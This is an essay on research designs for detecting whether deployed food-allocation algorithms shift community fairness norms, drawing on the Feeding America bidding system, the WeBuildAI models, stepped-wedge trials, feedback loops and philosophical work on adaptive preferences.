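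Canice Prendergast, an economist at the University of Chicago who helped design the bidding system, described the change in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017) and analysed its results in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022). One argument for the change was that Feeding America didn't know what each food bank already had. A food bank with a warehouse full of potatoes from local farms could reach the front of the queue and be offered more potatoes. Under the bidding system, it could save its shares to bid on cereal instead.

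The proposal met objections about fairness. One food bank director told the designers that he was a socialist and opposed a market. Others worried that large food banks, which had more staff to study the auctions, would outbid small ones. The designers responded with safeguards, including credit for small food banks and the option of having someone else bid for them.

The worry about small food banks combines a fairness standard, that a food bank shouldn't lose out because it is small, with a prediction that bidding would make it lose out. Prendergast found in 2022 that small food banks obtained more food per client under the new system than large ones. A director who learned this could drop the objection without changing any view about fairness. Di Tella and colleagues similarly found that land titles in Buenos Aires seemed to change beliefs about how the world works more than values.

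There are signs that the standard itself has survived. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Using Data Science to Get Food and Volunteers Where They're Needed Most*, which describes recent work with Feeding America, still treats it as a problem that larger food banks may secure donations more easily than smaller ones. But this is an outside observer's view, and the directors who objected in 2005 might see it differently.

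The socialist director's objection to markets as such is a better test, because it didn't depend on who would get the food. If he had come to think that bidding was a fair way to share food between charities, his standard would have changed. But even enthusiastic bidding would not show that it had, because someone who disapproves of a market may still bid carefully in it to get food that their own clients need.

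The system's survival also does not show that opinions changed. The safeguards brought the design closer to what its critics wanted, and people who had never waited in the queue replaced the directors who retired.

Attributing a change to the bidding system would be harder still. The whole network moved to the new system at about the same time, so no food banks were still using the queue for comparison. Hurricane Katrina struck in the same year, and the financial crisis followed three years later. Both could have changed how people in food banks thought about need and urgency.

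Interviewing the directors today would not recover the missing baseline, because people tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. Gregory Markus found this in a 1986 study of Americans who had given their political views in 1973 and tried to recall them in 1982. A director who gradually came to accept bidding might sincerely remember having had only minor doubts, and interviews would then understate the change. An account by one of the designers could overstate it, because a critic who was won over makes a better story than one who quietly retired.

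A retrospective account is more reliable about events that left a record. It can establish that people objected, what reasons they gave, which safeguards followed and how food banks behaved afterwards. Letters and minutes from before 2005 would be especially useful, because they were written before the twenty years of bidding that have influenced directors' memories, and because researchers could classify the arguments in them and ask today's directors to respond to the same ones. They would, however, over-represent people who spoke up, just as F2 had heard mostly from volunteers with complaints.

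## Rebuilding community models at intervals to measure change

Letters and minutes from before 2005 can show what Feeding America's directors argued about, but not how much weight each of them gave to need. The individual models from the WeBuildAI project in Pittsburgh record such weights. If a community kept its first models and asked the same people for new ones every year or two, researchers could compare the models and see whose standards had moved and in which direction.

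Before the launch, the food network could ask each participant to pick one charity from each of 100 randomly generated pairs, and researchers would fit a model to those choices. The participant would also answer a fixed set of 50 pairs. At every later wave, the participant would get 100 new random pairs and the same 50 fixed ones. Lee and colleagues gave all their participants the same 50 test pairs, but only once.

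They also considered an open system in which people could join at any time and update their models by giving more answers. That might suit a working algorithm, but pooling the new answers with the old would spoil the measurement. Someone who gave 100 answers before the launch and 100 two years later would have a single model between their earlier and later views. Researchers need to keep every answer with its date and the exact descriptions of the charities, so that they can refit the models for every wave in the same way.

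Nobody seems to have rebuilt a community's models like this while the system based on them was in use. Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, name lack of follow-up as a weakness of participatory methods. The simple outcome measures they list are the number and diversity of participants and the public's trust in the technology, none of which records what anyone considers fair. The closest precedent is the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, who fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, but the study ran over days rather than years and no system was deployed.

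### When all the weights double

The obvious way to compare two models is to subtract one set of weights from the other, and it can give the wrong answer. WeBuildAI's method, which adds noise to a weighted sum of features, is called a random utility model. With two features, travel time and poverty, the probability of choosing charity A over charity B is

P(A) = Φ((β₁ × difference in travel time + β₂ × difference in poverty rate) / (σ√2))

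This is the earlier formula from Pittsburgh, with the size of the noise written out as σ. Doubling both the weights and σ leaves every probability unchanged, so researchers can't estimate the weights and the noise separately, however many answers they collect. They usually set σ to 1, as in the earlier example, which means the weights they report are really β/σ. A participant whose noise halves will therefore seem to care twice as much about everything.

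Suppose a volunteer's first model has a weight of −0.04 per minute of travel and 0.02 per percentage point of poverty. The volunteer would then accept an extra 0.02/0.04 = 0.5 minutes of driving to reach an area with a poverty rate one point higher. The table compares this model with two that researchers might find at the next wave. The last column concerns a charity that is 10 minutes farther away than the alternative, in an area where the poverty rate is 30 points higher.

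| Weights on travel and poverty | Value of one poverty point | Chance of choosing the farther, poorer charity |
|---|---|---|
| −0.04 and 0.02 (first model) | half a minute | 56% |
| −0.08 and 0.04 | half a minute | 61% |
| −0.08 and 0.02 | a quarter of a minute | 44% |

In the second row, both weights have doubled and the trade-off is the same. The volunteer applies the old standard more consistently, perhaps after some practice. In the third row, the trade-off has changed, and the volunteer now usually picks the nearer charity.

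Even the third row has more than one explanation. The volunteer may have come to mind driving twice as much, or may mind it as much as before but care half as much about poverty and choose twice as consistently. Both explanations produce weights of −0.08 and 0.02, and no set of paired choices between these two features can tell them apart. More features can help. If poverty, food access and waiting time all lost half their value in minutes but kept the same value relative to one another, the simplest explanation would be a change in how the volunteer feels about driving.

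Transport economists have faced this problem for decades, because they use the same kind of model to estimate what travellers would pay for a shorter journey. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, points out that researchers can fix the weight on one feature and estimate the scale instead. If they fix the weight on travel time at −1 in every wave, the other weights are in minutes, and the scale parameter shows how consistent the choices are. *logitr* (2022), which describes software for such models, also warns against directly comparing ordinary weights estimated from different datasets, because the noise may differ between them, which would change the weights but not their ratios.

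The scale is also worth reporting. Lee and colleagues noticed that their fitted models predicted poorly for participants who said they applied their rules inconsistently. If a community became more consistent after a launch but kept the same trade-offs, the change would matter for predicting its choices, but it would not be drift in the community's fairness norm.

### Ratios and choices

A ratio is unreliable when its denominator is small or uncertain. If the volunteer's answers are compatible with a travel weight between −0.02 and −0.06, a poverty point could be worth between a third of a minute and a full minute, before allowing for uncertainty about the poverty weight. For someone who hardly cares about driving, the ratio can be enormous or change sign from one wave to the next. Hess notes that any feature can serve as the unit of value, so researchers should choose one that matters to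 nearly everyone, and choose it before the second wave.

A change of scale can also cause a false alarm. Lee and colleagues rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, with travel time covering 0 to 60 minutes. A weight of −0.04 per minute becomes −2.4 on that scale. If the network expanded and the researchers stretched the scale to 90 minutes, a volunteer whose preferences hadn't changed would get a weight of −3.6. The ratio of the poverty weight to the travel weight would change too, unless the researchers converted the weights back into percentage points and minutes.

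The alternative is to compare predicted choices on the fixed pairs. Changing the noise alters how confident a prediction is, but not which charity the model favours, so the first two models in the table predict the same choices. This approach also works better when features overlap. Lee and colleagues used both the poverty rate and household income, and excluded improbable combinations such as very high income with very high poverty. One wave's model might give more weight to poverty and the next to income, although both predict nearly the same choices.

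However, the result depends on which pairs are in the set. The volunteer's first model favours a charity 10 minutes farther away if the poverty rate there is more than 20 points higher. Under the changed trade-off, the gap has to exceed 40 points. Only pairs with a gap between 20 and 40 points reveal the change, and a fixed set without any would show perfect agreement. Researchers should therefore include pairs spread across the range of plausible trade-offs, and report how many reversals favour the nearer charity and how many favour the farther one. If the split is even, noise is a likelier explanation than drift.

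Keswani and colleagues compared their models on 10,000 random pairs of patients and corrected for agreement by chance. Two models that agree on 80% of pairs, when chance alone would produce 50% agreement, score (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. They also split participants at the median by how steady their answers to repeated pairs were and by how stable their models were. Participants with steadier answers usually had more stable models, but 49 of the 404 had steadier answers and less stable models, and 55 had the reverse. Comparing models can evidently reveal instability that a handful of repeated questions misses, though part of the mismatch must arise because models fitted to 60 answers are imprecise.

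Another option is to keep the first model unchanged and test how well it predicts later answers. Keswani and colleagues did this for the 153 participants who were less stable on both measures. In three of four tests, errors rose with the number of questions since the model's training. This happened without any software being deployed, so a first model that predicts worse every year is not by itself evidence that the software changed anyone. The network would need the same figures from cities without the software.

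### Practice, other people's models and turnover

Building a model can change the views it records, as writing rules did for some WeBuildAI participants. The difference between someone's first and second models will therefore include whatever they learned from building the first. A partial remedy is to treat the first attempt as practice, repeat it a few weeks later, and take the baseline only when two successive models agree about as well as noise allows. But some people's views may never settle. Keswani and colleagues suggest that participants who kept using many features might not yet have formed a view, or might prefer to weigh each case in full.

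The effect of seeing other people's models is harder to deal with, because the Pittsburgh tool was designed to show dispatchers each group's rankings. F3, the staff member whose rules and choices had differed, said she might use those rankings to break a tie between two similar organisations. V6, the volunteer whose priorities differed from the staff's, hoped staff would notice the difference and reconsider. If staff moved towards the volunteers' trade-offs after using such a tool for two years, the cause could be either the deliveries or the rankings. The network could tell which by hiding the rankings from a randomly chosen half of its dispatchers. For everyone else, it should collect each wave's models before showing them the results.

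People also leave between rebuilds. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) distinguishes changes in who the stakeholders are from changes in existing stakeholders' values, and warns against assuming that the stakeholders will stay the same throughout a system's life. Suppose 20 volunteers build models, and on average they value a poverty point at 0.5 minutes. Two years later, 8 have left and been replaced. The 12 who stayed have moved from 0.5 to 0.45, and the newcomers average 0.3. The overall average has fallen by 0.11, to 0.39. Only 0.03 of that fall comes from people changing their views, and the other 0.08 comes from the replacements. The software might have caused even the replacement part, if it put off volunteers who cared most about poverty.

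Participants can drop out even when rounds are less than two years apart. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026), the number of stakeholders interviewed fell from 16 in the first round to 12 in the second, mainly because the others were short of time. Finding comparable replacements requires knowing how the original participants were recruited, which may be impossible to reconstruct. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 AI projects that involved stakeholders and found that many recruitment details were undocumented.

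In a small group, everyone's trade-off can move in the same direction by chance. If each person's were equally likely to move up or down, three staff members would all move in the same direction one time in four. That probability falls below 5% only with six or more people (2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%), and the calculation assumes that they didn't influence one another, which colleagues usually do. However, WeBuildAI's three staff participants were all the staff who oversaw matching. Their models describe that whole group, with no sampling error, so the researchers could report what happened to each of them without generalising to anybody else.

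Having few answers per person is a reason to pool everyone into one model, but a pooled model can miss changes in norms even if it predicts choices well. It could stay the same while half the volunteers came to care more about poverty and the other half less. For the kidney data, Sheraz and colleagues found that one type of model predicted choices almost equally well whether they fitted it to each person separately or to everyone together (91.9% against 91.5% in one dataset, 89.9% against 90.9% in the other). In Keswani and colleagues' study, a pooled model did worse than individual ones, but it was also a different type of model.

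Finally, people may come to care about something that isn't among the models' features. F3 valued the human dispatcher because a computer would never know that someone at one charity loves peaches and makes pies with them. Suppose that after two years of spoiled lettuce, volunteers start caring about refrigerators. The pairs don't mention refrigerators, so volunteers may guess that larger charities have them, and the models will show a new preference for larger charities. If volunteers don't make that guess, the models won't show that their standard has changed. An open question at every wave ("What else did you want to know?") would at least reveal the missing feature. Adding refrigerators to all the pairs would make the new weights hard to compare with the old ones, so it's better to use the old features for half the pairs and the expanded set for the rest.

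### Taking part and living under the system

Most residents of a city that uses the food software will never build a model. For example, in one student organisation in *Botender* (2025), a study of a tool for designing chatbots for online communities, 6 people took part in the design for a community of 429 members. If views change only among the people who build models, building them may have caused the change, rather than the software.

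In 1949, the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a way to separate such effects. His four-group design was meant for experiments in which an initial test might itself change people or alter how they respond to the treatment. Half the participants take the initial test, and some people in each half receive the treatment. For the food network, building a model serves as the initial test and living under the software is the treatment. In each city, a lottery among willing residents decides who builds a model before launch. Another lottery decides which cities get the software, since nobody can assign it to individual residents. Two years later, everyone answers the same fixed pairs.

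Here are some invented results, showing how often people chose the needier charity:

| | Software in use | Software not in use |
|---|---|---|
| Built a model before launch | 52% | 62% |
| Did not build a model | 58% | 66% |

Suppose the builders chose the needier charity 66% of the time at the start. Because a lottery picked them, the other residents would have answered about the same. The group that neither built a model nor lived with the software is still at 66%, so there is no sign of a background change. Building a model alone lowered the figure by 4 points, and the software alone lowered it by 8. Among builders in cities with the software, the figure fell by 14 points, 2 more than the sum of the separate effects. Perhaps thinking hard about food allocation made these builders notice the deliveries more.

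If researchers had followed only builders and subtracted the change in the other cities, they would have estimated the software's effect at 14 − 4 = 10 points, which is correct for builders but too large for everyone else. The 2-point difference would be very hard to detect, however, because with 500 people in each group, each answering one pair, its standard error would be more than 4 points even if the cities had no local influences.

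The network would also need to hold back a new group of residents for each wave, because those who have answered 50 pairs about charities no longer count as untouched. *PolicyCraft* (2024) contains a modest version of this idea. Students wrote rules for their classes in randomly formed groups, and the researchers then surveyed university students who had not been involved. But these outsiders only rated the quality, clarity and feasibility of the rules. They didn't live under the rules, and nobody measured whether their own standards had changed.

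A community that builds a model but doesn't deploy it fills the top right-hand cell of the table. This already happens by accident. One researcher interviewed for *RelAItionship Building* recalled a collaboration that broke down just before deployment. Such cases make poor comparisons, because whatever ended the project (a quarrel, say, or a lack of money) could also have affected people's views about fairness. Participants may also resent having spent hours on a model that nobody used. Choosing one community by lottery to launch later is better than cancelling a launch, and telling both communities at the start that the wait could be long should reduce the effect of disappointment on the results.

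Participation also involves spending time with researchers, which influenced donor D2's view of the algorithm in Pittsburgh. *Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services* (2025) describes one way to reduce this influence. After deploying the third version of a data tool for staff meetings at a homelessness organisation, the researchers stayed away for about eight months so that staff could use it without feeling watched or turning to a researcher for help. They then returned to observe three meetings and interview staff. The study examined how staff used data rather than what they thought was fair, but a similar absence between waves would work well for the food network.

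### Retraining on judgments the software has influenced

So far, the software has kept the same weights. A network that collects new models every two years will want to use them, and it will then be relying on residents' answers both to measure change and to build the next version of the software. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) classes this as a model feedback loop, in which a model's training data depend on decisions based on its own earlier predictions. The effects may become visible only after the model has been in use for some time.

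The broader term is performative prediction, which covers cases where a deployed model changes the data it will later face. Most earlier work on retraining with human feedback treated people's underlying preferences as something the model could not affect. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops that assumption and lets the model and the preferences change together. It concerns systems that generate content, but a toy version for food shows why the loop matters. Suppose that between waves, residents move a quarter of the way from their own standard towards the software's:

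new standard = old standard + ¼ × (software's weight on need − old standard)

Residents start at 70 and the software at 50. After the first wave, residents are at 70 + ¼ × (50 − 70) = 65. The network then retrains the software to match them, and both stay at 65, so every later survey will show an exact match between the software and public opinion.

Suppose a second city has identical residents, but its software starts at 90. Residents move up to 75, the network retrains the software to 75, and the software again matches their standard exactly. Residents of the two cities began with the same standard and ended 10 points apart because the first versions of their software differed, though neither city still uses its first version. Someone who looked only at the current models would miss this change, because each community would appear to have exactly the system it wanted.

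The preserved first models would reveal this, since they show 70 in both cities. They could also be used in retraining, much like the reference data that developers mix into each round in the 2026 paper. If the first city's network set the software halfway between the original 70 and the current 65, residents would face a weight of 67.5 and start moving back up. Repeating this would eventually return them to 70. This approach assumes that 70 was right. If residents had lowered their standard because they learned that long drives spoil food, the network would be using their old opinions to gradually reverse a sensible change of mind.

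Retraining also makes the deployment effect harder to define, because residents in year four have lived under two versions. The network should record which version each city used and when, and could retrain later in some cities than in others. If it retrains everywhere on the same day, it won't be able to separate the effect of the new version from that of longer exposure to the old one.

### What the first model leaves out

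Like an old survey answer, a first model can't show what the same person would choose today if the launch had never happened, so it needs a comparison population just as much.

F3's choices reflected her daily work before there was an algorithm, so her preserved model records a standard already influenced by that earlier arrangement.

Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow people's earlier preferences, their later ones, neither, or some combination, and conclude that the answer depends on why the preferences changed. People's choices alone rarely show the reason. Researchers could learn more by repeating the blind choice that participants in Pittsburgh made between two models of themselves, this time offering each participant their first model and their latest. A participant who picked the older model would be rejecting their own recent choices, which would suggest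 that those choices came from tiredness or habit rather than a change of mind.

If a volunteer picks the newer model, the choice is harder to interpret, because anyone who has adapted to the software will probably prefer the model that reflects the adaptation. Researchers would also have to ask for the volunteer's reasons. If the reason is that long drives spoil the food, researchers can check it against the delivery records. But a volunteer who says that need and distance should count equally because that's how food gets shared out may well have learned that standard from the software.

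## Combining the designs to separate rival explanations

A volunteer who gives distance more weight after two years of deliveries may have learned that long drives spoil food, got used to the software's rule, or come to understand the word "need" differently. A city's average may also move because the people who disagreed stopped answering. None of the designs covered so far rules out all of these explanations, but a network with enough cities could combine the designs in one study.

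### Seven yearly waves

Suppose the food network serves 70 cities, and a lottery decides which half gets the software first:

| | Waves 1 and 2 | Waves 3 to 5 | Waves 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 early cities | Dispatchers decide | Software gives need a weight of 50 | Half keep this rule, half switch to a weight of 90 |
| 35 late cities | Dispatchers decide | Dispatchers decide | Software gives need a weight of 50 |

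The main result is the change between waves 2 and 5 in the early cities minus the change in the late ones. By wave 5, residents of the early cities have lived with the software for three years. The late cities have had the same food prices and national news, and the lottery keeps directors from choosing the order. The two waves before launch show how much answers change without the software. From wave 6, the cities differ in both launch date and rule, so researchers would need the methods for staggered rollouts.

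Panels lose members over time, so every wave surveys a fresh sample alongside the returning panel of residents. *Raking for estimation and inference in panel models with nonignorable attrition* (2025) uses data from the Understanding America Study, a panel that loses 7–8% of its members a year, and finds that those who dropped out had been worse with numbers than those who stayed. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (2013) argues for fresh samples because researchers can use them to detect and correct bias from such dropout.

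Fresh samples also help because people answering for the first time have no earlier rating to stay consistent with. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* points out that when a study follows the same people before and after a launch, the earlier condition can affect their later answers. A resident who rated need at 70 while dispatchers were in charge might repeat that number to be consistent, which would hide some of the drift.

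In each city, perhaps ten volunteers chosen by lottery also build individual models before the launch and rebuild them at waves 5 and 7. Their models can show whether residents would accept fewer minutes of driving to reach a poorer area, which a rating of need cannot. Building a model may change people's views, so these 700 people stay out of the main comparison.

The questionnaire has to measure more than the weight residents give to need. Residents also predict their neighbours' answers, choose between fixed pairs of charities, and say what they think of AI in general. They answer factual questions too, such as how much food spoils on a forty-minute drive. Anchoring vignettes help check for response shift.

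Making half the cities wait three years needs a justification. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* accepts a phased launch if the purpose is to deliver a benefit and phasing is unavoidable. If the main purpose is research, delay is ethical only when there is real doubt about whether the intervention helps. A network that could convert every city within a year would therefore have to be truly unsure whether its software helps. It would also have to regard both 50 and 90 as reasonable weights, since people's food depends on them.

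### What each explanation predicts

Two of the tests need extra questions. One needs a fairness question unrelated to need or distance, such as whether a daughter who nursed her parents should inherit more than her brothers. The other checks whether a change has spread to other domains, so it needs a question about the same trade-off for another good, such as whether a mobile clinic should visit a sicker village or a nearer one.

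| Explanation | Direction | With more exposure | Unrelated fairness questions | Other domains | After withdrawal or a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation to the system | Towards the software's weights | Larger | No change | Perhaps a smaller change in the same direction | Fades, perhaps slowly, or follows the new rule |
| New facts about need or distance | Wherever the facts point | Larger among people who see or hear about deliveries | No change | Changes only where the same facts apply | Lasts, unless a new rule brings new facts |
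| General change in attitudes to AI | Approval of the software moves, with no clear effect on the weight for need | Similar in all cities | No change if AI isn't mentioned | Appears in questions about AI in other fields | No effect |
| Response shift | Either way, often towards the software's definition of need | Larger among people who know the definition | No change, unless people use every scale differently | Follows the word "need" | May last until people learn another definition |
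| Dropout | Towards the software's weights if its critics leave | Larger where more people leave | Changes if those who leave differ on these too | Changes if those who leave differ on these too | Remains in the panel, mostly absent from fresh samples |

These predictions are deductions from what each explanation means, and real changes will often have several causes at once.

The direction of change is weak evidence if there is only one rule. Residents start at a weight of 70 and the software uses 50, so residents' weights should fall if they adapt to the software, but also if they learn that long drives spoil food. Switching the software to a weight of 90 in half the early cities separates these explanations better. Residents who adapt to whatever rule they live under should start moving back up, while those who have learned about spoilage should stay where they are or fall further, because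 the new rule sends more vans on long drives.

A parole experiment suggests that people can move towards the values built into a system. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) compared parole decisions made without help with decisions made using AI assistance and explanations of its fairness. Most tests found significantly less bias in the assisted group, and the paper suggests that participants may have shifted towards the values in the explanations. However, the explanations gave participants reasons to accept a rule, which people don't get from just seeing an allocation, such as where a delivery van goes. Participants could also have changed their decisions while keeping their old standards.

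For the exposure test, the lottery provides a cleaner comparison than differences between richer and poorer neighbourhoods, because chance alone determined which cities started early. At wave 7, the early cities that kept the original rule have used it for five years and the late cities for two. If the software's effect levels off after two years, though, the two groups will look the same even if residents did adapt.

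A network is unlikely to switch off useful software just so that researchers can test persistence. Cities that drop the software for their own reasons are poor evidence, because residents may have returned to the old standard first and turned against the software as a result. Changing the rule by lottery avoids this problem and leaves the network with working software everywhere.

### Explanations that still look alike

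Adaptation and learning can't be told apart when the facts support the rule and the rule never changes. Withdrawing the rule might not distinguish them either, because adaptation can persist, as it did when the laboratory workers kept some of their higher demands after losing a minimum wage, and people can forget facts they learned. The factual questions help only partly, because residents who have adapted to seeing distant charities go without might come to believe that those charities don't need much food. They would then report as fact a belief that adaptation produced.

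Response shift can also be mistaken for adaptation, since both move answers towards the software's weights and grow with exposure. Concrete pairs and vignettes make the two easier to tell apart, but a resident who has learned to see need as an income-based score may judge the pairs that way too.

Fresh samples distinguish dropout from adaptation only if critics of the software answer a new survey as readily as anyone else. If critics throw away every letter from the network, the panel and the fresh samples will be biased in the same direction. An independent survey that doesn't mention food until it has started would make this shared bias less likely. If critics have moved away, fresh samples will accurately describe the people who remain, and only the panel's earlier records can show that the population changed.

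Comparing cities cancels out a national change in attitudes to AI but not a local one, and the launch may itself make residents more or less favourable towards AI. If the software's success makes people trust computers more, and that trust leads them to accept its weights, the change in attitude is how the adaptation happened, rather than a rival explanation for it.

With this many questions and tests, some results will, by chance, seem to support an explanation. In the parole experiment, three comparisons were no longer significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. The network should name its main outcome and write down its version of the table before the first launch.

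### How many people and how many cities

The sample has to be large enough to detect a plausible effect. Suppose ratings of need have a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation between a person's ratings at waves 2 and 5 is 0.6, and the true effect is 3 points. The variance of a person's change is

2 × 25² × (1 − 0.6) = 500

which is a standard deviation of about 22 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect in a test at the 5% level, the number of people in each arm (the early or the late group) is

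n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 500 / 3² ≈ 870

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

This would be enough if a separate lottery assigned each resident, but here whole cities get the software, and residents of one city tend to change together. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* explains that researchers have to inflate the sample to allow for this. With m people per site and a within-site correlation of ρ, the usual multiplier is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 people in each city and a correlation of 0.02 in their changes, it is

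1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98

Each arm then needs about 1,725 people, or 35 cities. *Chronic pain self-management for older adults* used the same kind of approximation to plan a trial, calculating each person's change, averaging the changes within each site and comparing the site averages.

The within-site correlation is the least certain figure. A trial protocol, *The effectiveness of a Supported Self-management task-shifting intervention for adult depression*, gives 0.01 to 0.05 as the usual range. The study would need 26 cities per arm at 0.01 and 61 at 0.05. That range comes from health research, and nobody seems to have published an estimate for changes in fairness judgments, so the network should estimate its own from waves 1 and 2.

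Interviewing more people in each city reduces the number of cities needed, but only up to a point. With 200 people per city instead of 50, the study still needs 22 cities per arm, and it would need 18 even if every resident answered. Detecting an effect of 2 points instead of 3 would take 78 cities per arm with the original 50 people in each.

Dropout increases these numbers. *Changing cluster composition in cluster randomised controlled trials* gives the standard adjustment, which is to divide the required sample size by the share of people expected to stay. If 8% of the panel leaves each year, 72% will remain from wave 1 to wave 5, so the network has to recruit 70 people per city to finish with 50. This adjustment doesn't correct the bias that arises if the people who leave have different views from those who stay.

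Some savings are possible. Because a lottery chose the early cities, the two groups differ before launch only by chance, and researchers don't have to subtract the whole initial difference. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021) considers estimates of the form

difference after launch − β × difference before launch

Difference-in-differences sets β to 1, but with random timing any fixed β gives an unbiased estimate. With a correlation of 0.6, the estimate is most precise when β is 0.6, which reduces the required sample from 870 people per arm to about 700 before the adjustment for cities. Ignoring the earlier answers (β = 0) would raise it to about 1,090. *Comparing different ways of calculating sample size for two independent means* (Clifton, Birks and Clifton, 2018) works through the same choice with results from an earlier medical trial.

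The effect of changing the rule is harder to detect, because the comparison splits the early cities into groups of 17 and 18. The study would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the groups at wave 7. If residents' views moved up under the new rule while the others' continued to move down, the gap might reach 6 points, which the study would have about a 98% chance of detecting. This is another reason to prefer a new rule on the far side of residents' original view to simply withdrawing the old one, since after a withdrawal their views could at most return to where they started.

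With 70 cities, this trial would be unusually large. *Stepped wedge randomised controlled trials*, a review of 37 trials published between 2010 and 2014, found a median of 17 sites and a median length of 18 months. The longest trial ran for 96 months and the largest had 128 sites, so a six-year study of 70 cities is within the range of past trials, at least in health care. Feeding America's network of more than 200 food banks has enough sites.

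A study of a single city that uses the software can reliably detect only large effects. A within-site correlation of 0.02 implies that local events move a city's average by about 3 points in a typical period (the standard deviation is √(0.02 × 500) ≈ 3.2). If researchers compare that city with one that doesn't use the software, and survey 1,000 people in each, they have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 13 points. They would miss a 10-point effect, such as a fall from 70 to 60, about 40% of the time. With 20 comparison cities, they would have the same chance of detecting an effect of about 9 points. With only two cities, they would also need data from other cities to estimate how much local events matter.

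When a single charity with 40 staff is compared with a similar charity elsewhere, the figure is 14 points even if local events had no influence. Such a charity can't establish by itself that the software was responsible, but it can describe how its people's views changed and ask the same questions as other charities so that someone can later combine the answers.

### Whether a change is a problem

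Even if the 70-city study shows that the software lowered the weight on need by 3 points, the network still has to decide whether the drop is a concern.

In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter that dates from 1983, the philosopher Jon Elster asks why people's wants should decide what is just if the available options have shaped those wants. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes declares them sour. He would say he loses nothing if others eat them, but he thinks they're sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for giving them to someone else. Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences. A network would make the same mistake if it defended its software by citing approval that the software had produced.

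The economist Amartya Sen is more concerned with people who have been deprived for so long that they no longer complain. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, describes his main example, a 1944 survey near Calcutta, a year after the Great Bengal Famine. In the survey, 45.6% of widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5% of widows, although widows tended to be especially badly off in health and nutrition. The widows may have expected less, or they may have reserved "ill" for worse health than the widowers did, which would be response shift. The distinction hardly matters for Sen's purpose, because in either case the widows' ratings were a bad guide to what they lacked.

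According to Nussbaum, Elster expects changes that come from learning to be hard to reverse, whereas adaptive preferences can easily reverse when circumstances do. The withdrawal test relies on this difference, but it works better for cases like the fox and the sour grapes than for Sen's widows, whose lifelong habits could outlast the conditions that produced them. A person who has learned something may also change their mind when they learn more.

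Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, separates several processes that others group together. The food survey would register three of them quite differently:

- A resigned resident still thinks need should count for 70 but no longer believes that their opinion matters. The survey shows no drift, although complaints to the network stop.
- A resident with sour grapes decides, without evidence, that distant charities don't really need the food. The answers to the factual questions change, and only delivery records or visits to the charities can expose the error.
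- A resident who has made what Breakey calls a Hellenistic adaptation gives up a wish because it is unlikely to come true and wanting it causes frustration. The standard itself moves, with no false belief involved.

Breakey defends the last of these as reasonable, since people are usually happier without desires they can't satisfy. That defence is much weaker for a fairness norm. Someone who stops longing to be a singer bears the loss and also gets the peace of mind, but when residents of a well-supplied district stop expecting food to reach a distant one, they get the peace of mind while other people go without. Breakey himself advises caution about giving adaptive preferences certain roles in politics.

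Nussbaum raises a different objection to Elster, that adapting to limits is often sensible. Children who want to fly like birds give up the idea and are probably better off for it, whereas people under feudalism lost something when they gave up on political equality. The psychological process may be the same in both cases. She argues that the cases differ because people have a right to equality but no right to fly, so nobody can tell good adaptation from bad without a theory of what people are entitled to.

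If she is right, no experiment alone can settle the question. The estimate could be −3 whether residents had learned about spoiled food or lost hope. An outside cause also doesn't discredit a view. Breakey imagines a woman whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child and who now loves the game. Her parents caused the preference, but stopping her from playing would still harm her. A norm could also drift into resignation in a city that never had the software, where the deployment effect would be zero.

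One alternative is to ask whether people would endorse a preference after examining it, a test that Breakey takes from the philosopher Donald Bruckner. The network could tell residents what the study found and ask whether they stand by their new answers. This respects their judgment, but people who have thoroughly adapted may endorse the adaptation.

Outsiders can also see resignation where there is none. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Ingrid Robeyns accepts that adaptive preferences are real but cites a review by David Clark that found only limited evidence for them in development studies. She also reports Serene Khader's warning that observers may mistake a practical constraint for a state of mind. Residents who accept a heavier weight on distance may know that the network has six vans and can't afford a seventh. They might want the system to give more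 weight to need once there is money for fuel. Researchers could check this by asking in the survey what residents would choose with twice as many vans.

Writers on AI face the same difficulty. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, separate permissible changes in preferences from manipulation, while *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that philosophers still disagree about which changes are legitimate. Kanwal and Tran want changes to be grounded in evidence and endorsed on reflection, among other conditions. Franklin and colleagues also discuss people's preferences about how their own preferences should change, which a survey can record before the launch. Residents could say at wave 1 that they would want to revise their standard if long drives turned out to spoil food, but not merely because they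 had grown used to shorter ones. Those answers wouldn't be neutral either, since they would reflect life under the dispatchers, but the software wouldn't have influenced them.

The network could then compare the reasons residents give at wave 5 with the ones they accepted in advance, and check the factual claims against its records. If a third of the food on long drives did spoil, a 3-point fall is a sensible response, and refrigerated vans might reverse it. If the food arrived in good condition and residents can say only that this is how things are done now, the network should give their approval of the software less weight and examine more closely what the distant charities are going without.
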